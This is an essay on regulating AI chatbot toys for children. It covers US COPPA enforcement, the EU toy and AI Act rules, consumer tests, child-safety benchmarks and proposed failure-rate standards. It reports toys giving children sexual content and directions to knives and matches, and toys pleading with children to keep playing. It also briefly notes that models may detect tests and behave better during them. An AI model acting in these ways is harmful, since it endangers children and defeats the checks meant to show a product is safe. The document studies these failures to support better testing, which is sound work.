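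Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty but didn't have to pay it because it couldn't afford to. It must delete the data unless parents consent to the company keeping it, and make sure any outside software it uses complies with COPPA. Like VTech's, the settlement changed how the company handled data and left the toy on the market. AI toy makers can also be liable if outside software in their products collects children's data without parental consent.

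Many companies probably don't expect the FTC to notice them. Egelman counts an average of two COPPA enforcement actions a year, against thousands of likely violations, and cites research in which app developers worried much more about being removed from an app store. Toy makers now face a similar threat from retailers. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reported on December 3 that Amazon had removed AI toys from at least eight brands, including Miko and Curio, according to the advocacy group Fairplay. More than 150 organizations and experts had asked Amazon to remove them ten days earlier. Amazon says that brands must now get its approval before selling AI toys and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. It has not explained how it will judge them, and Fairplay said that Amazon had missed a few toys.

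### A rule that follows the child

COPPA covers several cases that the state toy bans miss. When a software update turns a toy into a chatbot, the new service has to comply as soon as it collects a child's information, regardless of when the family bought the toy. A children's chatbot on a phone inside a plush bear, or in a pair of glasses, also has to comply once it collects a child's information, because COPPA applies whether or not the product is a toy.

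COPPA protects only children under 13, so a 14-year-old with an Apitor robot gets none of its protection. California's ban, as signed, covers toys for children under 16. COPPA is also much weaker for products meant for a general audience. A company that makes a household robot for adults has no COPPA duties toward a six-year-old who talks to the robot every day, unless the company actually knows that it is collecting a child's information. The company therefore faces less legal risk if it knows less about its users.

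Egelman cites the ad company ironSource, which said it didn't know it was receiving data from children's apps, although the data came from developers with names like "BabyBus Kid Games" and "For Little Kids". In 2020 a federal court in New Mexico held that an ad network is liable only if it has a "direct and clear awareness", and that automated data signals don't meet that standard. A model company might make the same argument. Thousands of times a day, its servers may receive an instruction to play a teddy bear talking to a four-year-old, without any employee reading it.

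Egelman would replace the actual knowledge standard with "constructive knowledge", which holds a company responsible for what it could easily work out from information it already has. This would move much of the burden from thousands of small developers, who have not managed it well, to a few large firms. In the 2018 research, 1,280 children's apps sent personal information to Facebook, and only 75 of them correctly signaled that the user was a child. Toy makers may be no better at setting up the safety tools that model companies offer them.

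The FTC has started to deal with one part of the problem. Checking a user's age may require collecting a child's information, which could itself violate COPPA. In February 2026 the agency said it would not bring cases against companies for collecting information without parental consent to determine a user's age, if they meet several conditions. The agency also plans to review the COPPA rule on this point, according to Barlow (2026) in *FTC Announces COPPA Policy Enforcement Statement*. Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement* stresses that companies must still comply with the rest of COPPA. The policy makes it less risky for companies to find out a user's age, but they can still avoid asking if they would rather not know.

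Even full compliance with COPPA would do little about what a toy says. A parent can give informed consent to every use of a child's data and still have a toy bear that explains how to light a match. Parents' right to see the information collected from their child might help them notice such a reply, but that information may not include the toy's side of the conversation. The right is also less useful when the company deletes its records quickly, as a privacy law would encourage.

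## The EU's toy rules and AI Act

The European Union chose standards rather than a ban. A company can sell a talking teddy bear for four-year-olds in all 27 member countries if the bear complies with EU law, mainly the Toy Safety Regulation and the AI Act. The regulation covers the whole bear, and the AI Act covers the software that makes it talk. Unlike COPPA, both laws deal with AI explicitly. But the AI Act's strictest rules for toys do not start until August 2, 2028, and most of the Toy Safety Regulation does not apply until August 1, 2030.

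Suppose a company wants to sell a plush bear for ages 3 to 8. The bear connects over Wi-Fi to a general-purpose model, remembers the child and will chat about anything.

### The bear as a toy

The Toy Safety Regulation, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), entered into force on January 1, 2026, and will replace a directive from 2009. It covers products for children under 14 to play with, even if play is not their only purpose. The test is whether a parent can reasonably assume, from a product's functions, size and other characteristics, that it is for play at that age. A "16+" label would therefore not exempt a cuddly robot with a lullaby mode, and a household robot could be a toy if children's play is one of its purposes. Ordinary game consoles, software and products for supervised use in schools are not toys.

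Under the general safety requirement, a toy must not endanger the health or safety of the child or anyone else when used as intended or in a foreseeable way, taking account of how children behave. The regulation also sets particular requirements for mechanical, fire, chemical, electrical, hygiene and radioactivity hazards. These can be very detailed (pliable toy material, for example, may release no more than 2 milligrams of lead per kilogram), but none of them deals with conversation.

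Legislators deliberately left conversation out of the Toy Safety Regulation's specific rules. According to the recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, the regulation has no particular requirements for "other hazards stemming from the incorporation of artificial intelligence into toys" because toys with AI must comply with the AI Act. The regulation's general safety requirement still applies to a talking bear, so passing a lead test would not excuse a maker whose bear gave dangerous advice.

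Before selling the bear, the maker must carry out a safety assessment that lists the hazards and how a child might be exposed to them. A recital adds that the assessment of a connected toy should, where appropriate, cover health risks, "including any risk posed to mental health". Recitals only guide interpretation, although the European Parliament's *Toy safety* presents the mental health check as one of the new law's protections. The article that creates the duty names the same kinds of hazard as the particular requirements. For AI toys, it adds only that the maker must consider children's "particular vulnerabilities".

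Makers probably have a binding duty to assess emotional dependence, because the general requirement protects "health" without limiting it to physical health, and the recital shows what legislators had in mind. A maker could dispute this, but a European authority would be in a much better position than the American CPSC, whose acting chairman thinks it has no authority over psychological harm.

### Who checks the bear

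The maker can show that the bear meets many of the requirements by following harmonised standards. These are technical standards written by European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, that the European Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal. If the bear complies with one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements which that standard covers, so complying with a standard for seams and stuffing creates no presumption about what the bear tells a child.

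If harmonised standards cover all the relevant safety requirements and the maker has followed them, the maker uses a procedure called module A. The maker itself checks the bear, writes up the evidence and declares that the bear complies. Nobody outside the company has to examine the bear before sale, whereas American law requires a laboratory test for physical hazards.

If the standards don't exist, or the maker has followed only some of them, the maker must use module B, in which a notified body (an outside organization authorized by a member country) examines the design and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. Module C then requires the maker to ensure that the bears it produces match the approved design. The Commission can write "common specifications" to replace a missing standard, but only in exceptional cases.

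It is unclear which procedure our bear needs. Under Article 26 of the Toy Safety Regulation, the standards must cover all the relevant requirements "identified in the safety assessment". If the assessment identifies dangerous advice or emotional dependence as a risk, module A seems to require a harmonised standard for that risk. No such standard appears to exist, so the bear would need module B. But one recital refers only to the "particular" safety requirements, which do not cover conversation. On that reading, a maker could use module A after following ordinary standards for physical hazards.

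The article should prevail over the recital, but it gives makers an incentive to leave the risks of conversation out of their assessments. A company that records those risks has to pay for an outside examination, when it could otherwise approve the bear itself. Authorities can demand the file and reject a careless assessment, but the bear will probably be in shops by then.

Under Module B, a notified body may certify a design from documents alone, which makes little sense for a toy whose replies vary. It must review the certificate when necessary and at least every five years, but language models change much faster than that. The maker must report any change that may affect safety and get it approved, though it can only report changes it knows about. Under this rule, switching to another company's model should trigger a new examination.

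Once the assessment is complete, the maker puts the CE mark on the bear. This mark is the maker's own declaration of compliance, even when a notified body was involved. The maker also creates a digital product passport, an online record that anyone can open by scanning a code on the toy. The passport lists the laws and standards the toy complies with and any notified body that certified it. It must also list certain allergenic fragrances in the toy, but it does not have to name the language model.

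Customs officers will check automatically that each imported toy has a passport. That should stop the most careless importers, but a passport does not prove that the toy is safe.

The regulation also handles software updates better than the California and New York bans do. A toy must stay safe throughout its "foreseeable period of use", so a maker that used an update to turn a singing bear into a companion six months after sale would still be responsible for the result. An outside company that modifies a toy and then sells it can take on the manufacturer's duties if the change makes the toy more dangerous and the original maker had not planned it. Parents who modify their own child's toy do not take on those duties.

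### AI Act rules for every talking toy

Some parts of the AI Act apply to the bear even if it is not high-risk. Article 5, reproduced with the latest changes in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits certain practices, including exploiting people's age-related vulnerabilities in a way that materially distorts their behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An authority does not have to prove that the company intended this, because the effect is enough.

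This prohibition could apply to a toy bear that pleads with a child not to stop playing. The plea would exploit the child's age, and a child who kept playing because of it would have changed their behavior. Significant harm is much harder to show, because nobody has followed children with AI toys for long enough. A bear that answers one question about matches probably falls outside the prohibition, because the answer, though dangerous, is hard to describe as exploiting the child's age to change what the child does.

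In 2026 legislators added prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images and recordings of identifiable people without consent. These do not seem to cover a toy bear that describes sexual role play to a child, but their design could be useful for toys. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a system that was not intended for such material is illegal only if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company failed to take "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. Such a prohibition works much like a performance standard and, unlike Maryland's bill, allows for occasional failures.

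Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. It also requires synthetic speech to carry a machine-readable mark, which a child cannot hear. Disclosure is useful to a parent but much less useful to a four-year-old, who can be told that a toy bear is a computer and still treat it as a friend.

### When the bear is high-risk

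Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product that contains it. One listed use is emotion recognition from biometric data, which can include a person's voice. If our bear inferred sadness from a child's tone, it would probably be high-risk for that reason alone. Inferring sadness only from the words "I'm sad" would not fall under this use, because the words are not biometric data.

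Article 6(1) sets two conditions for products, and both must be met. The AI system must be a safety component of a product that certain EU safety laws cover, or must itself be such a product. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product. EU toy law is one of those laws, but the legal status of a talking toy bear is hard to determine.

The Omnibus rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or user assistance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The maker of our bear would argue that the model is there to entertain, but an authority would reply that if its guardrails fail, the model may give a small child instructions for lighting a match.

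*EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, by the law firm William Fry, gives the example of software that makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The software is a safety component even if its maker describes it only in terms of efficiency, because its failure could cause an explosion. A failure in the bear would cause harm less directly, since the child has to act on the advice. But under toy law, makers should consider how children behave, and it is quite foreseeable that a four-year-old would copy a beloved bear. The model is therefore probably best read as a safety component.

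The definition fits emotional dependence badly. A toy bear that tells a child it will miss them may be working as the company intended, so nothing has failed. The poor fit matters less if the risk of dangerous advice already makes the system high-risk, because the maker then has to manage the system's other risks too.

The definition might also, oddly, discourage makers from using AI safety filters. A second AI model added to block harmful replies is plainly a safety component, because its purpose is to reduce risk. A company that wanted to avoid the high-risk rules might instead use a simple list of forbidden words, which would probably work less well.

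The condition about outside assessment is confusing because toy law requires such an assessment only when the maker has not followed standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A company that has followed them could argue that its bear needs no outside assessment and so cannot be high-risk. Under a recital in the Toy Safety Regulation, however, the maker's choice of procedure should not affect the classification. According to William Fry, the Commission takes the same view in its draft guidelines.

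According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026), those guidelines were due by February 2, 2026. They came out on May 19, before the Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component, and they are not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A toy maker therefore has good reason to assume that its bear is high-risk, but cannot be certain until a court decides.

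The Omnibus confirms that the maker of a high-risk AI toy may still assess its own product instead of having an outside body examine it, but only if it has followed standards for both the toy and the AI. Common specifications can take the place of either set of standards.

| Toy standards | AI Act standards | Who assesses a high-risk bear |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, and the maker follows them | Complete, and the maker follows them | The maker |
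| Complete, and the maker follows them | Missing, or the maker follows only some | A notified body |
| Missing, or the maker follows only some | Any | A notified body |

A lack of standards should therefore lead to more outside checking. If the high-risk rules applied today, without finished AI standards, every high-risk bear would need a notified body. The number of competent notified bodies would then limit how many bears could reach the market, and the rules might act as a temporary ban on the rest.

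The maker of a toy bear classed as high-risk would have to manage its risks, document how the system works, protect it against attacks and run a quality management system. It would also have to monitor the bear after sale and report serious incidents. This is mostly a management-based standard. The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate and robust, but sets no maximum rate of bad replies.

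A toy maker cannot do all this alone, because it did not train the model. The AI Act therefore requires the model's supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will provide, and the Omnibus makes violations of this duty punishable by fines. A company that has clearly specified that its AI system must not be turned into a high-risk system is exempt from some related duties to cooperate. Model companies may find it easier to forbid the use of their models in toys than to help toy makers comply. That would at least make it difficult for a toy maker using such a model to complete an honest assessment.

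### The years before the rules apply

The Omnibus postponed the start of the high-risk rules for AI in products from August 2027 to August 2028. For listed uses such as emotion recognition, it postponed the start from August 2026 to December 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of connected products, has a separate timetable.

| Date | What starts to apply to the bear |
|---|---|
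| February 2, 2025 | Ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities |
| August 2, 2026 | Duty to disclose that the bear uses AI, and to mark speech from new systems |
| December 2, 2026 | Duty to mark speech from systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for emotion recognition |
| December 11, 2027 | Main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024 |
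| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in toys |
| August 1, 2030 | Toy Safety Regulation |

A child who receives a bear at the end of 2026 will have it about 19 months before the high-risk rules apply and 43 months before the new toy rules do. California's ban, by contrast, should keep such bears out of shops throughout that period and for five months after Europe's new toy rules start.

Some bears may avoid the high-risk rules for longer. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before August 2, 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the AI unchanged, even if a newer language model would be safer. The exemption may not last long for toys that rely on remote language models, because model companies withdraw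 old models. Moving the bear to a different one would probably count as a significant change, though the Omnibus does not settle that.

The transition in toy law is stricter. Shops may keep selling toys that reached the market under the old directive before August 2030, but this exemption appears to cover only those individual toys. Identical bears that the company supplies later must comply with the new regulation.

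The postponement happened mainly because the AI standards were late. CEN and CENELEC are writing them to turn the AI Act's broad requirements into procedures that companies can follow, but in July 2026 legislators still described the work as delayed. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the extra time should give companies access to the standards before the duties begin. The Omnibus also tells the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together. A standard for talking toys might eventually come from such a request, but nothing requires the standards bodies to write one specifically for toys.

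Notified bodies also need time, because a laboratory that measures lead in paint may lack the expertise to examine a language model. Existing notified bodies for toys can assess AI under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules for toys start.

Children have some protection in the meantime. The 2009 toy directive includes a general safety requirement, which authorities can use against a toy that meets all the specific requirements but still presents a risk. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, fills gaps in the toy rules by covering online sales, a rapid alert system for dangerous products, and consumers' rights to information and a remedy. If an authority in one country found that a toy bear was giving children dangerous advice, it could order the bear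 off the market and alert authorities in other countries.

The Cyber Resilience Act will cover cyberattacks on the bear and weaknesses in its software. Connected toys that speak or film count as "important" products and need an outside assessment unless the maker has followed suitable standards or certification schemes. EU rules for radio equipment already require some privacy and security safeguards in connected toys. A doll like Cayla, which let strangers connect without a password, would be hard to defend under these rules, but none of them covers what the bear says.

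### How well the design works

The European approach has advantages over a ban on toys that contain companion chatbots. Its general safety requirement does not depend on a definition of companionship, so the law would still cover the bear if its maker removed its memory. The prohibition on exploiting children also applies when the same model runs in a phone or a pair of glasses. Standards can change without a new law, and the protection does not expire. Useful toys can stay on sale if their makers can show they are safe.

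The Toy Safety Regulation gives the Commission a power close to a category ban. From 2030, it can restrict, withdraw or recall a whole category of toys that presents a risk despite meeting the particular requirements. It can do so only if national authorities are handling the risk differently and no other procedure in the regulation can deal with it. The power is a useful last resort, but at least some national authorities must first take the problem seriously.

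National governments have less freedom, because the Toy Safety Regulation forbids member countries to prohibit compliant toys on health and safety grounds. In October 2026, the Anglo Celt's *Carberry calls for restrictions on AI Chatbots in Children’s Toys* (2026) reported a call for restrictions in Ireland. Once the regulation applies, Ireland could act against toys it found unsafe, but it could not copy California and ban every toy with a companion chatbot. A single set of rules helps honest companies, but it also prevents one country from trying a moratorium that others could learn from.

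Emotional dependence remains the biggest gap in the rules themselves. Only a recital mentions mental health, and the AI Act's definition of a safety component is better suited to malfunctions than to a toy that children become too attached to. The Commission may be trying to address this through the proposed EU Kids Act. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said when presenting the proposal in September 2026 that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. The proposal covers online services, and it is unclear whether a chatbot inside a toy would count as one.

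Enforcement is a more immediate problem. According to the recitals of the Toy Safety Regulation, many unsafe and non-compliant toys were still on the EU market under the old directive. In Britain, which has left the EU but based its toy law on the same directive, *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reported in November that at least 28 AI chatbot toys were on sale with no evidence of safety testing. One was a plush bunny for toddlers that gave sexualized replies. Self-assessment can work for a company that expects someone to read its file, but a seller that never wrote one has already ignored the requirement to assess its toys. A ban would be easier to enforce against such a seller, because an inspector would only have to show that the toy contained a forbidden chatbot.

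The new regulation should help by treating listings for non-compliant toys as illegal content, which requires online marketplaces to deal with them. Its automatic customs checks will also make it harder to import toys without any paperwork.

For now, the European system has much less effect on the toys in shops than its written rules suggest. Its structure suits a changing technology better than a list of banned toys does, but its most useful parts start in 2028 and 2030 and depend on standards that are already late. Europe could have kept AI toys off the market until those standards were ready. California has in effect chosen to keep them off the market, but it has not ordered any standards. Even a well-run notified body would have trouble assessing the bear today, because neither law specifies how many conversations to test, who should play the child, or how many bad replies are too many.

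## Whether tests can show that a talking toy is safe

Consumer groups and university researchers have already tested AI toys, although no law prescribed a method. They have found serious faults, and at least one company repaired its toy as a result. Showing that a toy has no serious faults left is much harder, and some possible harms would not appear in any test before sale.

### The tests so far

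PIRG first tested AI toys in 2025. Murray and colleagues asked each toy a list of questions at the start of a conversation and again later in a longer conversation of ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to 5 on the two toys that had an age setting. Experts in developmental psychology approved the approach, but no children took part. The results are sample replies without failure rates, so they show what a toy can say but not how often.

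Early in a conversation, all three working toys mostly deflected questions about sex, drugs and violence. They differed more when asked where to find dangerous objects. Curio's Grok gave a location only for plastic bags, Miko 3 for plastic bags and matches, and Kumma for plastic bags, matches, knives and pills. The result also depends on how hard the tester pushes. Murray and colleagues mention that a friend of a *New York Times* reporter got another Curio toy to say where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns, but only after more aggressive prompting.

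The toys differed more in long conversations. Grok would talk about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, but refused to let a tester have weapons, even when the tester was pretending to be a Norse warrior. Kumma went from the children's cartoon *Peppa Pig* to ideas for a date and then, once the tester mentioned "kink", to a list of sexual practices. It kept adding explicit topics that the tester had not raised.

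Particle.news' *Expanded Tests Find AI Toys Deliver Sexual Content* summarizes PIRG and NBC News' tests of five toys, published in December 2025. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny drifted from childish chatter to talk of bondage in long conversations, and a plush toy called Miiloo gave detailed instructions for using knives and matches.

PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), two of them, the Alilo bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda, gave sexually explicit answers and directions to dangerous objects, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. Belsky reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (2026) that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's then removed the toys PIRG had flagged.

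Common Sense Media's study comes closer to giving a failure rate. Its researchers tested Miko 3, Grem and Bondu with accounts set to ages 6 to 13, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026). More than a quarter of the replies were inappropriate, and Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". But that share depends on what the testers asked, so it is not the rate a family would see in ordinary play. Common Sense Media also chose not to publish ratings for individual toys, according to WCBM's *AI-enabled toy warning from Common Sense Media*, so its result is a warning about the whole category and a shop could not use it to decide which of the three toys to stock.

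The University of Cambridge study is the only one of these that observed children. Over a year, researchers watched young children play with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio that uses an OpenAI chatbot. Christ's College, Cambridge says they also ran an online survey and held focus groups with early-years educators. The observations covered 14 children from family centers in London, according to Galaxus' *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*.

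The children often struggled to hold a conversation with Gabbo. UNB's *Researchers warn AI toys for toddlers may misread emotions, call for regulation* reports that the toy missed their interruptions and could not tell a child's voice from an adult's. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo told the child not to worry and said it was happy. Dezeen (2026) adds that the toy repeatedly blocked social and pretend play. However, the researchers thought such toys could support language development, according to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026).

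Gabbo's reply to the sad child contained nothing dangerous or obscene, so it would have passed a test for forbidden content alone. Fourteen children are also too few to reveal rare problems. If none of them had reacted badly in a particular way, up to 19 percent of similar children could still do so, at the 95 percent confidence level.

### What happened to Kumma

PIRG published its findings about FoloToy's Kumma bear on November 13, 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* reported that FoloToy took all its toys off sale while it upgraded their software. The National (2025) says the changes followed an internal safety audit.

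Kumma was back on sale within about a month. PIRG tested it again in December and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about kink. In the November 2026 tests, it cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, and long conversations were where the original bear had done worst.

Kumma's recovery suggests that a company can fix dangerous content quickly once someone finds it. But it doesn't show that bans are unnecessary, because Alilo had a similar warning and did much worse. Alilo told NBC News in December 2025 that it was doing a "rigorous and detailed" review. A year later its bunny, which it markets for children as young as 3, again gave PIRG's testers explicit sexual advice.

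Nobody outside FoloToy can easily tell why Kumma improved. The company might have chosen a better model, written stricter instructions or added a filter that checks each reply. FoloToy is also less open than before about which model its toys use. This makes a good test result less useful, because a parent cannot tell whether next month's Kumma will run on the same software as the one PIRG tested.

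PIRG also found that model companies do little to vet developers before giving them access. Da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* describes a March 2026 study in which major AI companies asked for only an email address and a credit card, and PIRG's researchers built a teddy bear chatbot in 15 minutes.

### How many conversations are enough

A good reply is only weak evidence that a toy is safe, although one bad reply proves that it can fail. Suppose a laboratory holds *n* independent conversations with a toy and all of them go well. If the toy fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, taken as the rate at which this chance is 5 percent, is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

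A laboratory needs about 3,000 test conversations without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a toy fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A tester who has only ten conversations, all without a failure, cannot rule out a failure rate of 25 percent at the same confidence level.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a popular product. If all the toys running on one system hold a million conversations a day, that rate means 100 failures every day. That might be tolerable if each failure were a tactless joke, but it would be much harder to accept if each one gave a small child instructions for lighting a match.

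The test can also reject good toys. If no failures were allowed, a toy that fails in only 1 in 100,000 conversations, a tenth of the limit, would still have about a 26 percent chance of being rejected in a test of 30,000 conversations. Its maker might then repeat the test until the toy passed, so a laboratory would have to report every attempt.

The longer a conversation runs, the more likely a toy is to give a bad reply. If the chance of a bad reply is 0.1 percent at each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 turns is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5 percent. To keep that chance below 1 in 10,000, the toy could give a bad reply in no more than about 2 of every million turns.

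Turns in a conversation are not independent, because a toy's guardrails can weaken as the conversation goes on. A toy that never fails in the first 40 turns and then has a 0.5 percent chance of failing at each of the next ten would fail in about 5 percent of 50-turn conversations. A laboratory that stopped each conversation after 20 turns could run a million of them and never see a failure.

Time is a practical limit if people have to talk to the toy aloud. At ten minutes each, 30,000 conversations take 5,000 hours. A laboratory could run 50 toys day and night and finish in just over four days, but it would need software to play the child.

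### Benchmarks for child safety

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or conversations with a method for scoring the replies. At least four benchmarks published in 2025 and 2026 deal with language models and children. They test the models through text, which is much faster than talking to a toy.

*MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) tested whether six models would refuse unsuitable requests from children. The study, by researchers at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, drew partly on a chatbot that a middle school had used. Results varied substantially with the instructions the model was given. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) tested well-known models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, and found what it calls critical safety deficiencies.

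Neither of those age groups includes the youngest owners of AI toys. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also covers ages 0 to 6. Among the 47 models tested, the more interactive ones tended to be less age-appropriate, with a correlation of −0.48. That correlation allows for exceptions and doesn't prove that interactivity causes the problem. The finding is still awkward for toy makers because they are selling lively conversation.

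The closest benchmark to a toy test is KIDBench, for ages 7 to 11, described in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, May 2026). It includes conversations in which software plays a child over several turns. A language model grades the tested model's replies from 1 to 5 against criteria based on developmental psychology.

Arif and colleagues compared prompts that gave no sign of a child, sounded like a child, or came with an explicit age. Childlike wording raised scores by 8.6 to 46.8 percent, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9 to 30.4 percent. A toy maker can therefore make a model safer by telling it the listener's age, and a model's score without that information is weak evidence of the toy's safety.

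In the longer conversations, quality fell by as much as 0.959 points, almost a quarter of the range of possible grades. This fits PIRG's experience with Kumma, Alilo and GoLabs. Safety also varied between languages and countries, so a toy that passed in English would need another test before a company sold it in Polish.

None of these papers covers the newest models. The strongest models on sale in December 2026 came out after KIDBench, and the 2025 benchmarks tested even older ones. Their scores may remain relevant for cheap toys that use old models, but a company choosing a new model would have to run the tests itself. It could do so with *MinorBench*, which is open-source, or with the data and code that Jiao and colleagues have released.

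Using a language model as the grader makes large tests affordable, but the grader makes mistakes. People can check the replies it flags, but nobody looks at the bad replies it misses, so those are a bigger problem. If the grader catches only half of all bad replies, a clean result in 30,000 conversations shows a failure rate below about 2 in 10,000, instead of the 1 in 10,000 it would show with a perfect grader. A laboratory can estimate the share the grader misses by having people grade a sample that includes known bad replies.

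### From a clean test to a safe toy

A test measures safety only for conversations like the ones it contains. An adult or a program playing a four-year-old will probably ask clear questions and wait for the answer. The children in the Cambridge study interrupted and expected the toy to join in a pretend game. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* quotes George Looker, who runs the children's charity Babyzone, asking for products "actually tested with real children in mind".

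It would be irresponsible for researchers to let children spend thousands of hours trying to get sexual content out of a toy bear. A sensible approach is to have software imitate a child and look for dangerous replies, while a smaller number of supervised children show how the toy handles ordinary play. With parents' consent, recordings of those sessions could also be used to make the software's imitation more realistic.

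A certificate can also go out of date when the model changes, or when the toy maker rewrites the instructions or lets the toy remember more. Some models may detect a test and behave better during it, so even an unchanged toy could do worse at home than in the laboratory.

The largest gap in testing is the effect of long-term use. A laboratory can simulate a year of conversations in a day, but not how they would affect a child. The potential harms of AI toys therefore fall into three groups, depending on whether and when anyone can measure them.

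| Harm | When it can be measured | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous or sexual content | Before sale | Many simulated conversations, some of them long |
| Unexpected recording or photographs | Before sale | Inspection of the toy and the data it sends |
| Pleas to keep playing | Before sale | Counting the toy's replies to goodbyes |
| Injuries after dangerous advice | Only in use | Reports from parents and hospitals |
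| Less time for sleep, friends and other play | Only in use | Usage records and family diaries |
| Emotional dependence | No agreed measure | Studies over months, once researchers agree what to count |
| Weaker bonds with caregivers | No agreed measure | Studies over years, with a comparison group |

An inspector could find some faults before sale in an hour, without any statistics. Murray and colleagues paid for the Miko subscription that advertised screen-time limits, set a 30-minute limit, and found that the robot kept running past it. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the Ropet robotic pet took photographs in a mode that was supposed to prevent them.

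Tests of how a toy responds to goodbyes need repeated trials because its replies can vary. When a tester said they were leaving, Curio's Grok sometimes signed off cheerfully and sometimes suggested doing something fun together instead. Miko 3 responded to "I want to play with my friends" by starting a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether Miko intended this to hold the child's attention. A standard does not need to settle that question, because a laboratory can count how often a toy responds to a goodbye in a way that could delay it.

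Dependence is much harder to test for because affection for a toy is not a harm. According to CapRadio's account of the Common Sense Media study, magical thinking is normal and healthy in children aged 5 and under. Many children are miserable when they lose an ordinary stuffed rabbit, so the rabbit would also fail a test that counted distress. Researchers would need a measure that distinguishes a child who is attached to a toy from one who starts to avoid other people. Until they have one, a regulator can restrict features that seem likely to encourage dependence, such as the gems that Miko 3 gives children for playing every day, but cannot say how much the restriction helps.

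### What a workable standard could look like

A regulator could write a useful standard now if it covered only the harms that a laboratory can test. Certification would mean that a toy rarely produces dangerous or sexual content and that its controls work. The label should make clear to parents that the toy has not been certified as a good companion for a child.

The test set would contain ordinary play, direct questions about dangerous objects, and gradual attempts to move the conversation towards adult subjects, with a version for each age group the maker wants to sell to. Part of the set should be public, so makers know what to aim for, and part should be secret and change regularly, so they cannot just prepare for the exact questions. Most conversations could run as text through the maker's own system. A few hundred should use recordings of children's speech played to the toy's microphone,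 because otherwise the test would miss transcription errors.

The laboratory should also buy some toys from shops and compare their replies with those of the system the maker submitted. Otherwise, a maker could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a less cautious one.

Some test conversations should last the equivalent of at least an hour. Murray and colleagues advise parents to test a toy for that long before giving it to a child, because 15 minutes is not enough to show whether its guardrails keep working. If the toy remembers earlier conversations, the simulated child should return on later days and mention those conversations.

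The maximum allowed failure rate should depend on how severe the failure is. For explicit sexual content or instructions for a dangerous act, the limit might be 1 in 10,000 conversations. The standard could require about 47,500 test conversations with no more than one such failure, which gives the same 95 percent confidence that the rate is below the limit as 30,000 with none. The longer test would reject fewer good toys. A toy that fails in 1 in 100,000 conversations would pass about 92 percent of the time instead of 74 percent. For milder faults, such as a plea to keep playing, a limit of 1 in 100 might be enough, and a toy could then pass with up to four failures in 1,000 conversations.

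These rates would apply to the test set, which would contain a far larger share of difficult conversations than normal play. If children rarely raise such subjects, the failure rate at home should be lower. The laboratory should report results for each type of conversation, because a toy with a good average could still fail nearly every time a child asks about matches.

The certificate would name the exact model version, instructions, filters and memory settings. Switching to another model would require repeating the full test. A small change to the instructions might need only 3,000 conversations, which software could complete quickly. A company should be able to install an urgent safety fix immediately and test it afterwards. Otherwise a maker in FoloToy's position would have to leave a known fault in place while it waited for a laboratory.

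Showing that a talking toy is safe would be difficult if the model company changed its model without notice. Toy makers would have to use a fixed version of the model or get a contract that guaranteed advance warning of changes. Because the toys' replies come from a server, a regulator could also repeat a small part of the test every week on toys already in use, which a laboratory can't do with the paint on a toy in a family's home.

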